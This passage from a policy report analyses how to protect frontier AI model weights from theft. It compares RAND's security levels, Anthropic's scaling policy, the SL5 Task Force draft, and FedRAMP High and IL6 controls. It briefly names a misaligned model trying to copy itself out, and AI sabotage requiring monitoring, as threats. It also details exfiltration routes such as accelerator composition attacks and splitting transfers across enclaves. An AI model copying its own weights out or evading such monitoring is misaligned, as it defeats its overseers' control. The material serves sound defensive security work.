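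Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND's summary says that only states could use "about a dozen" of the vectors. By either count, criminals or insiders could use most of the 38.

The scores determined where RAND put its defences. A measure against a given attack generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker could plausibly carry it out. Three examples show how this works:

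- **Flaws that already have a fix.** Free and commercial toolkits let people with very little expertise search for these, so the lowest level already requires staff computers to receive updates within about two weeks. At the third level, critical updates must reach them within two days.
- **Insiders.** RAND leaves insiders out of its second level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system protected at that level. The third level adds background checks, repeated screening and a program to detect insider threats.
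- **Side channels.** A computer's electromagnetic emissions can reveal what it is processing. Defences against the simplest such attacks first appear at the fourth level, and more advanced ones, such as adding noise, at the fifth. The experts disagreed sharply about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

Opinions converged for OC1 to OC3 but not for the state attackers. RAND warns that its estimates for states may be too low because most state operations never become public.

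The scores also describe a single operation, while a determined attacker can try many times. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### The five security levels

Each security level (SL) should stop the attacker class with the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the measures as benchmarks that developers can adapt, not as a standard for certification.

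| Level | Storage and use of the weights | People and access | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption where possible; storage mainly with ordinary cloud providers | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with logs and multifactor login | Yearly internal review |
| SL2 | Storage only on servers, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; a watch for stray copies | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions | Penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
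| SL3 | A few central locations; dedicated machines; interfaces that make copying hard | Approval by two people for changes to sensitive code; insider threat program | Elite outside team with employee credentials and access to the code |
| SL4 | Physically separate systems; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing | Guards and entry systems that one or two people cannot get past alone; no phones nearby | Deliberate attempts to smuggle the weights out |
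| SL5 | Complete network isolation, except for production use; formal verification of key hardware | Supervision of everyone who enters | Active search for unknown flaws |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, or most of their operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

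The higher levels also require independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers may have many zero-days at once.

Confidential computing, an SL4 measure, protects the weights while a model runs. The processor keeps them in a protected area, decrypts them there with a key that never leaves it, and runs only approved code. If this works, an administrator with full control of the server still cannot read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important, but in 2024 the versions available for AI processors did not protect against physical attacks.

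### Limiting interfaces and copies

At SL3, even authorized staff can no longer open the weight file directly. Under RAND's three options, researchers can use functions that the security team has approved, such as sending and receiving text, run any code they like on a system that releases only a little data, or work freely in a room without network connections, where they cannot bring in storage devices.

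The second option relies on the size of frontier models. RAND suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a 1-terabyte file. But stored weights often work well at lower precision, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own, so RAND advises developers to assume the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which is at most 100 gigabytes for this file. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could copy 100 gigabytes in two months.

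The quota also exceeds RAND's other suggested limit for this option, a total output of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that limit would be 10 gigabytes a year for all users combined, while 50 full quotas would total 600 gigabytes. A developer would have to base each person's quota on the total limit rather than on what seems reasonable for one person.

At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave the protected system, including answers to customers. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (a few hundred words of text) a second. A busy commercial server can produce more than that. The developer could serve more customers by running more protected systems, but each would hold another copy of the weights. The experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered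 them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others considered them ineffective and seriously disruptive.

RAND also recommends that, at SL3, no more than 20 people be able to copy the full weights and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. A developer following these rules could not treat delivering its weights to a new government region as a routine engineering task.

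### Government standards in RAND's levels

RAND uses government security standards as parts of its levels. No standard is equivalent to a whole level.

| Level | Government standard that RAND includes | What the standard protects |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171, and later Level 3 of the Defense Department's contractor certification (CMMC) | Controlled unclassified information on contractors' systems |
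| SL4 | Controls comparable to FedRAMP High, without requiring certification | Unclassified federal data in clouds |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence | The most sensitive classified information |

FedRAMP High is one of many items on the SL4 list, which also includes hardware output limits and a security team of about 100 people. A developer could fully meet FedRAMP High and still fall well short of SL4. The SL5 requirement goes beyond IL6, which covers information classified up to Secret.

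RAND also trusts ordinary clouds less at higher security levels. At SL1, a standard cloud provider is an advantage, because it has better guards and tools than most companies. At SL3, the weights need machines not shared with other organisations and a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4, though a specially built one might. At a minimum, the developer's hardware would need its own room.

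RAND's SL3 rule that no third-party service should have access to the weights is hard to reconcile with host-served models, because a host has to load the weights to run the model. RAND allows cloud storage at SL3, so it may have had other outside services in mind. SL4 is stricter and forbids third parties any access to the weights or the protected system. A developer that wanted SL4 for a host-served copy would need technology to keep the host's own staff out, and confidential computing is the measure most likely to do this.

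### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the first developers to publish frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's framework has changed the most in how firmly it binds the company. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained a 2023 pledge not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because keeping them alone might make it fall behind, which would harm safety.

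Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's plans refer to "ASL-3", the name of the safeguards it already applies to current models.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for every frontier developer |
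|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| The model can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Widely trusted AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects | Report on the systems' behaviour and on monitoring | Internal restrictions and monitoring, with no specific level for weight theft |
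| AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic has committed to ASL-3 but not to SL4. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its recommendation for the first threshold, and it does not claim that its systems meet any RAND security level.

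Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different threats. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats that ASL-3 must withstand. It reasoned that its main concern at that capability level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal method of defeating the safeguards was more likely than theft to cause this. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insider threats, so a developer that meets ASL-3 may not meet SL3.

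At the most dangerous threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that stealing the weights would not make even users backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Yet it suggests security roughly in line with SL4, which RAND designed to protect against standard state operations, not the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic also says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety agreement, which could justify a higher level.

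Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay development until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could put in place at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

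Outsiders have little evidence of which level any developer has reached. In a later study on protecting the research insights behind AI models, RAND thought that most frontier developers might already follow the practices in its lower levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which SL2 forbids, and that developers do not publicly state their levels.

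### Do the commitments cover hosted copies?

Anthropic's policy has no clause on weights held by a cloud partner or a government, so it sets no minimum security for them. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The officer could therefore refuse an agreement that left the weights badly protected.

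Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument about harm from the "theft of model weights", and it doesn't limit this to copies on their own systems, so an argument that left out copies held by outside hosts would arguably be incomplete. On this reading, a developer has to know how well its hosts protect the weights before it can make the argument.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and their safeguards. An agency could look there for evidence about hosted copies, but Anthropic may redact material to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with third parties. Those exceptions could easily cover the security of a classified deployment. Anthropic will disclose that it made each redaction.

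### How high must protection go?

RAND's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what works above SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limiting access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

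The pessimistic view is strongest for a model in ordinary commercial use, because the service has to stay online, accept text from strangers and decrypt its weights to answer them. Engineers also keep changing the software, and each change can introduce a new flaw. An attacker with a thousand specialists and several years needs to find only one way to reach the weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

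Even if no defence can stop a top-priority operation, SL3 and SL4 are still worth having. They should stop criminals, most insiders and most routine state espionage, and they may force a state to use one of its few OC5 operations on the theft. The case for going further depends on how much damage one hostile state could do with the weights. Anthropic separately objects that, even if high security is feasible, a developer that pauses alone to build it may lose ground to less careful rivals, and the world might be no safer.

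Work on SL5 has continued despite the doubts. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft of detailed requirements. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not bring developers to SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that only runs finished models, with links that let data pass in one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says operators could build such centres now with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. Few commercial services could work this way. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept a slower and less flexible service.

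## Which proposed weight protections do FedRAMP High and IL6 already require?

RAND wrote its security levels in its own terms, which makes them hard to check line by line against a government baseline. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, can be checked this way because it states its requirements as controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue on which both FedRAMP High and IL6 are based.

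### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project inside a US charity. Contributors to the draft included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but the task force notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

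The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chip features and staff vetting. The group updated the draft on 4 June and kept the version number 0.1.

The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5 class, which has about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, several years, and access that a state has built up over decades. The main intended user is a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is more valuable for internal work than for sale to customers.

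Besides preventing the theft of weights, the task force wants to prevent tampering and loss of service, and to protect research ideas, training inputs and model outputs. It counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but this version of the draft has no measures specific to that threat.

The draft is a partial overlay of 43 controls. It reproduces NIST's text for nearly all of them and adds guidance or fills in blanks. A developer would need many other controls, most of which the task force plans to take from existing high-security baselines. The complete overlay will build on IL6, but the task force has promised a control-by-control mapping between the two and not yet published it.

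That mapping will have to specify which part of IL6 takes precedence when two parts set different values. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool that also starts from IL6, gives the Defense Department's FedRAMP+ values precedence over those of the classified information overlay. DISA's rule is the reverse, so a developer that followed the catalog could adopt the wrong value wherever the two sets of values conflict.

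### Weight enclaves

Under the draft, a developer puts everything that handles its most capable models on a separate network with no outside connections. Remote offices can join this network if they meet the same building standards. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that must read the weights directly, such as those that train the model or run it to answer requests.

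Engineers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They develop it elsewhere, test it, sign it cryptographically and then install it. Experiments that an AI model designs also run outside the enclave, on confined machines without direct access to the weights.

Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. It can send out only a limited amount of data, so staff have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted storage devices. This may rule out training one model across several sites, which would require exchanging large volumes of data throughout the training. The task force lists the problem as an open question and suggests, as a speculative example, exchanging updates once a day on physical media.

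Other traffic between facilities on the wider network passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The draft's design suits a developer's internal research better than a government service. An IL6 service has to reach its users over SIPRNet, the Secret network, but the draft prohibits all external connections. RAND's own SL5 allows an exception for production use. Under the draft, an agency could reach a model only from premises that meet SL5. When an outside host serves a model to agencies, the draft is therefore most useful as a source of stricter individual controls.

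### Twelve protections compared

The table compares twelve of the draft's protections with the two government baselines. In the FedRAMP column, the entries for access, configuration, identification and physical controls come from FedRAMP's template for High. The other FedRAMP entries and all the IL6 entries come from the best public list, myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, whose publisher warns that it is not an authoritative source. Its closest column to FedRAMP High is "IL4 High", which can also include controls the Defense Department added. A provider would have to confirm the IL6 entries in CNSSI 1253 and its classified overlay.

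| Protection | FedRAMP High | IL6 | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) dual authorization | No | Yes | Two people approve operations on weights, and one must be a designated custodian |
| CM-7(5) authorized software only | Yes | Yes | Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave |
| SC-7(10) prevention of exfiltration | Yes | Yes | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
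| SC-7(21) isolation of system components | Yes | Yes | Machines that read the weights stay in an enclave at one facility |
| SC-49 hardware-enforced separation | No | No | The AI processor blocks the host computer from its memory |
| SC-28(3) protected storage for keys | No | Yes | The AI processor stores keys where the host computer cannot reach them |
| IA-3 device authentication | Yes | Yes | AI processors prove their identity with keys built into the chip |
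| SI-7(15) code authentication | Yes | Yes | AI processors check the signature on all code before running it |
| SR-9 tamper resistance | Yes | Yes | Protection covers the processor's computing cores and memory |
| PE-2(3) limits on unescorted access | No | Yes | Only staff with the company's highest clearance enter alone, and two must always be present |
| PE-3(8) entry vestibules | No | No | Interlocking doors at every entrance and exit of the protected area |
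| PE-19(1) emissions rules | No | Yes | Shielded rooms and conditioned power supplies |

FedRAMP High includes six of the twelve proposed protections, and IL6 includes ten. A "yes" means only that the baseline contains the control, because the organisation often decides how far it extends. Providers may still have protections marked "no". For example, many data centres have entry vestibules even though no baseline requires them.

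The same pattern holds for all 43 controls in the draft. myctrl.tools lists 22 of them in its IL4 High column. IL5 adds seven, mostly for supply chains and secure start-up of machines. IL6 adds four: dual authorization, limits on unescorted access, emissions rules, and the removal of cameras and microphones from secure areas.

Nine of the 43 do not appear at any level. They include screening of incoming data for attacks on AI models, custom-built replacements for untrustworthy components, and hardware separation between the AI processor and its host computer. The status of PM-12, which requires an insider threat program, is unclear from the list. Federal rules require organisations that handle classified information to have such a program, so an IL6 host should have one.

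DISA's guides did not make clear whether IL6 requires dual authorization, but this list applies AC-3(2), the dual authorization control, at IL6 and not at IL5. The requirement probably comes from the classified overlay, which is the main difference between the two control sets. But the host chooses which actions need two approvals, so it could require them for changes to its encryption keys and still let one administrator copy a weight file.

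### The same control with a different demand

Under many NIST controls, the organisation names the components, people or events covered, so two systems can meet the same control but protect quite different things. SC-7(10), the exfiltration control, is the clearest example.

NIST suggests many ways to prevent exfiltration, including data loss prevention tools, penetration tests and analysis of network traffic for unusual volumes or destinations. It also suggests disconnecting external network links, but a service with remote users needs some of them. A host can satisfy an assessor with monitoring tools alone, but these work only if they recognise the theft, which a skilled attacker will disguise.

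The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies first on a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave an enclave each second, and second on monitoring. The limit would slow a thief even if every alarm failed. Neither FedRAMP High nor IL6 requires such a limit, although both include SC-7(10).

CM-7(5) differs in a similar way. In an ordinary baseline, the organisation's list of approved programs could include a general programming tool, which an administrator could use to write a new program that reads the weights. The draft prevents this by banning interactive coding environments from the enclaves.

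A host could limit SI-7(15), the signature check, to operating system updates. Under the draft, the check applies to all code on the AI processors, including the small programs that perform individual calculations, and the processor repeats the check before running the code.

The draft also gives no number for the limit on outgoing data and no schedule for exfiltration tests. It lets developers choose which commands need dual authorization, although the task force tells them to focus on weights and the keys that protect them.

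### How slow must the connection be?

The time needed to copy a model out depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ speed in bits per second

The parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

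To make the copy take a year, the operator would have to limit the transfer to about 250 kilobits per second, which is 8 trillion bits divided by the 31.5 million seconds in a year. That is about 40,000 times slower than the 10-gigabit connection.

A thief may not need the whole file, so the last column of the table follows RAND's advice and assumes that a tenth of the file's size would be useful.

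| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 9 days |
| 250 kilobits per second | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 25 kilobits per second | 10 years | 1 year |

With a limit of 250 kilobits per second, the theft therefore takes a year only if the thief needs every byte. Under RAND's assumption it takes five weeks, and a developer would have to set the limit near 25 kilobits per second to make it take a full year.

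The slower limits still leave room for some text. At four bytes per token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step), 250 kilobits per second carries roughly 7,800 tokens a second, enough for about 260 people to get answers at once at 30 tokens a second each. At 25 kilobits per second, the number drops to 26. Compressing the text would raise both figures, but images and video would quickly use up the allowance. A specialised defence program could perhaps work within these limits, but a department-wide chat service could not.

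The task force acknowledges that its cap assumes a model is much larger than the output its users need, and it tells developers to find other controls where that is untrue. It also suggests ways to save capacity. A developer can strip out the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, combine results inside the enclave, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code.

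Rate limits on individual enclaves also protect less when the same model runs in several of them. If a host runs the model in four enclaves, each limited to 250 kilobits per second, a thief with access to all four could take a different quarter of the file from each and finish in three months instead of a year. To prevent this, the developer would have to divide one overall limit among the enclaves, which may be difficult when different companies host the copies.

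These times are minimums because they assume that the thief uses the entire connection, which would crowd out normal answers, and somebody would probably notice. If ordinary traffic takes up nine-tenths of the connection, the theft takes ten times as long, unless the thief controls the software well enough to replace real answers with pieces of the file.

The cap does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the draft pairs it with dual authorization and physical controls. It is also weak against distillation. A connection of 250 kilobits per second can carry a terabyte of the model's answers in a year, probably far more than someone would need to train an imitation.

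### Protection inside the AI processor

The draft also builds on confidential computing, RAND's SL4 measure for protecting weights while a model runs. It makes the AI processor, or accelerator, a separate security domain whose security does not depend on the computer it is plugged into.

When the accelerator starts, it checks that its maker signed its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and records what it loaded. It then signs this record with a key that never leaves the chip. Before sending weights to the accelerator, the sender can verify the record, a step known as attestation.

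The weights arrive encrypted. Before decrypting them, the accelerator blocks the host computer from the part of memory it will use. Large models run on many accelerators at once, so the chips also encrypt the data they exchange. When the work is done, the accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host computer reach that memory again.

With attestation, a developer whose model runs on another company's machines could release the decryption key only to a genuine accelerator running approved firmware. The host's administrators would then handle only encrypted files.

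Current chips do not fully support this design. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators are controlled from a protected area in the server's main processor, not by the accelerator itself. A flaw in that processor could undermine the protection. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks, though an attacker inside a data centre might open the machine and tap the chip directly.

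Another gap concerns what the task force calls composition attacks. A chip might accept only signed operations, including "copy this block of memory" and "send this block to the host". Both have legitimate uses, but an attacker who controls the host computer could issue them in a sequence that exports the weights. Checking signatures would not prevent this, because each operation is approved.

The task force sees two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's firmware checks each operation and the sequence they form. Or a developer can merge the operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. The second approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may make the developer's software harder to build. The task force is unsure whether either will work for tasks such as training.

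Chip makers fix these features in the design years before the chips reach a data centre, and developers cannot add them later, so buyers have to state their requirements early. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for 2028 or 2029.

FedRAMP High and IL6 cover little of this. IL6 includes controls on secure start-up, firmware and protected key storage, and CNSSI 1253 calls for start-up checks on every component that supports them. An accelerator that can check its own firmware should therefore do so at IL6. These checks help keep out altered firmware, but they do not stop the host's administrators from reading the weights, which the draft's SC-49 requirement is meant to prevent.

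### What the government can do that a company cannot

IL6's staff vetting is stronger than the draft's because it relies on government background investigations. Investigators can search records that private employers may not see, including those of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and an applicant who lies to them commits a federal crime.

The task force proposes a substitute with five sensitivity levels, from ordinary staff to the custodians of the weights. Each employee fills in a private version of the SF-86, the government's questionnaire for clearance applicants, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. The two highest levels add interviews with the employee and the employee's references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

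The task force calls this the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs" and admits that private vetting is inherently limited. Developers may need classified contracts, government intelligence or new legislation to defend against the attacker it has in mind. The task force has also not settled how to vet staff who are not US citizens, or how much monitoring the laws of states such as California and Illinois allow.

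A company also depends on the government for some equipment. The draft calls for commercial encryption devices validated at Level 3 of the federal standard FIPS 140-3, but notes that the government and its contractors can use a stronger type certified by the NSA. Private companies can use the government's program for trusted chip factories only if they hold a government contract.

The draft also differs from IL6 in who accredits the building. For IL6, a government agency must clear a commercial data centre. The draft takes its building rules from the stricter standards for compartmented intelligence, but the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether the building meets them. The task force itself asks whether that gives meaningful assurance.

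IL6 also has protections that the partial draft has not yet adopted. myctrl.tools lists more than 600 controls at IL6, compared with 410 at FedRAMP High, and 33 of them apply only at IL6. Several would make weights harder to steal. PE-3(3) requires guards around the clock, SC-41 lets an organisation disable ports that someone could use to attach a storage device, and SI-20 requires the organisation to plant data that would reveal a theft.

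A developer cannot simply rent these protections for its own research. DISA limits IL6 services to providers under contract to a federal agency, and the customers must be federal agencies or contractors that run Secret systems for the Defense Department. The clearance requirement also covers only the people who can reach the IL6 copy of the weights, so the engineers who work on the developer's original may have no clearance.

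### Where the two regimes fall on RAND's scale

Neither RAND nor the government has assigned FedRAMP High or IL6 a security level. The rough estimates below come from comparing the controls in each with RAND's measures.

| Area | FedRAMP High | IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | SL2 to SL3 | About SL4 |
| Staff vetting | SL2 to SL3 | SL3 to SL4 |
| Network isolation | SL2 to SL3 | About SL4 |
| Limits on reading and copying weights | SL2 at most | SL2, or somewhat higher if the host applies dual authorization to weights |
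| Protection while the model runs | Below SL4 | Below SL4 |
| Overall | About SL2, with parts of SL3 | About SL3, with parts of SL4 |

FedRAMP High covers the basic measures of SL2 well, including strong login methods, managed encryption and outside penetration tests. It also includes some SL3 measures, such as repeated staff screening and exercises that imitate a real attacker. But it allows a service to stay connected to the internet, and it does not require two people to approve access to the weights. Such a system would probably stop a capable professional working alone, but a large criminal group, or an employee of the host with the right access, might succeed.

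IL6 is much harder to attack from outside. Its separate hardware, closed network, cleared staff and protection against electronic emissions resemble RAND's SL4, and they should stop nearly all criminal attacks and many state operations. Its rules on what authorized people and software may do with a weight file are much weaker. It lacks SL3's ban on opening the file directly, as well as SL4's hardware output limits, confidential computing and ban on third-party access.

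RAND's levels are cumulative, so on a strict reading neither regime would rate above SL2, because both lack limits that SL3 requires. That probably underrates IL6, since an outsider who cannot reach its network gains little from a loose rule inside it. But the network's isolation does not stop an insider, or malicious code that arrives in a software update.

IL6 could arguably be placed higher. The United States trusts it with Secret information that foreign intelligence services seek, so it presumably withstands many of their operations. It still falls short of SL5, which calls for protection at the Top Secret level. Whether it reaches SL4 depends on measures that the government's rules leave to the host. A host that capped outgoing data, encrypted weights in use and limited access to a few people could come close to SL4, while another with the same authorization could leave the weight file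 open to any cleared administrator.

The estimates could be a level too high or too low, because nobody has published the results of a realistic attempt to steal weights from a FedRAMP High or IL6 service. The classified overlay may also set stricter values than the control names suggest. The FedRAMP High estimate is becoming less certain because providers now choose many values themselves.

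## How much does an authorization prove about security?

The estimates for FedRAMP High and IL6 assume that an authorized host implements every control in its baseline. But a baseline only lists requirements. An authorization is evidence that an assessor tested the controls at some point, government reviewers looked at the results, and an official accepted the remaining risk. Those people can make mistakes, and even when they do their jobs properly, they can miss a weakness that nobody asked them to look for.

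In *RFC-0020 FedRAMP Authorization Designations*, a proposal to rename its approvals, FedRAMP described a Rev5 approval as a point-in-time assessment based primarily on "a review of filed paperwork". It also warned that some agency security officials do not read the authorization package, and that some take inappropriate risks because they wrongly believe that FedRAMP or another agency oversees the service for them.

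### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365, including email and Teams, for sensitive government work. In March 2026, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation of GCC High's approval, based on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

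The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, after reviews by an assessor Microsoft had hired and by the department's own staff. FedRAMP began its final check that April. Its reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit, and reviewers cannot confirm it without knowing these steps.

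Microsoft replied that diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked for only one service, the email system Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where on the route encryption started and stopped. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail the reviewers wanted, and the review never got past Exchange. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

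In October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended its review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. Microsoft objected, and so did the Justice Department, which already depended on the product. Pete Waterman, who became director in the summer of 2024, opened a new review with a different team. That team examined evidence other than the diagrams, but got through only two of the many services. It found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

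FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The reviewers reasoned that refusing would hurt agencies already using it, and that approval with conditions and continued oversight was the better option. In a cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, noted that the service carried unknown risks, and urged agencies to read the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

The reviewers said they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, so their doubts do not show that it was insecure. The case is stronger evidence against the authorization than against the product. Agencies could use the service throughout the review, and each new customer made it harder to refuse authorization. The authorization package contained the warning, but an official who checked only whether the service was "FedRAMP authorized" would have missed it.

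### Microsoft's and FedRAMP's replies

Microsoft rejects this account. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft executive responsible for Office 365, called the reporting flawed and the technical review comprehensive and exhaustive. He wrote that the remaining items went into a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of fixes that is a normal part of FedRAMP authorizations, and that continuous monitoring and annual audits have followed. He did not address the reviewers' lack of confidence.

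Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had never received that verdict, that it had since met the conditions of its approval, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The last point is partly fair, since a provider cannot easily meet an undefined requirement, but FedRAMP did send a template.

The General Services Administration did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. A 2024 White House memorandum had gone further and called for an expert program that could analyse and validate providers' claims. FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Agencies also often lack the staff for thorough reviews, so the assessors do much of the checking.

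### Who pays the assessor?

Providers pay their own assessors, which FedRAMP saw as a potential conflict of interest. According to ProPublica, it encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they would not raise with their clients or include in official reports. A former reviewer said that in 2020 Coalfire and its successor, Kratos, both used this channel to report that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly.

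Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams that FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to respond. FedRAMP later decided that Kratos should push Microsoft harder and put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The General Services Administration says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that an assessor with doubts should record them as a formal finding.

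If the former reviewer is right, the private channel helped FedRAMP but not the agencies. An agency that relied on the assessor's official report would have read a more favourable opinion than the assessor held.

An independent assessor also depends on what the provider lets it see. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, says it brought the matter to the government itself.

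### The stolen signing key

Attackers have got into authorized clouds. In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyber incidents, explains how the group got in. FedRAMP had authorized the government service that the group entered, which ProPublica identifies as GCC, a cheaper version of GCC High.

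When someone logs in to such a service, an identity system issues a token, a small file signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and lets the user in. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make valid tokens without anyone's password.

SC-12, which covers the management of cryptographic keys and is in every full FedRAMP baseline, should have limited the damage. Microsoft managed its keys and planned to retire this one in March 2021, but it postponed the retirement because of difficulties with the system that handled keys for consumer accounts. The key should also have worked only for consumer mail, but a separate flaw led the mail service for businesses and governments to accept it.

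SC-12 lets each organization set its own key management requirements. An assessor of the government service would probably have found a procedure in place, and would have had little reason to ask whether a key from a consumer product could open government mailboxes. The board found that other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the government update FedRAMP and set up special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

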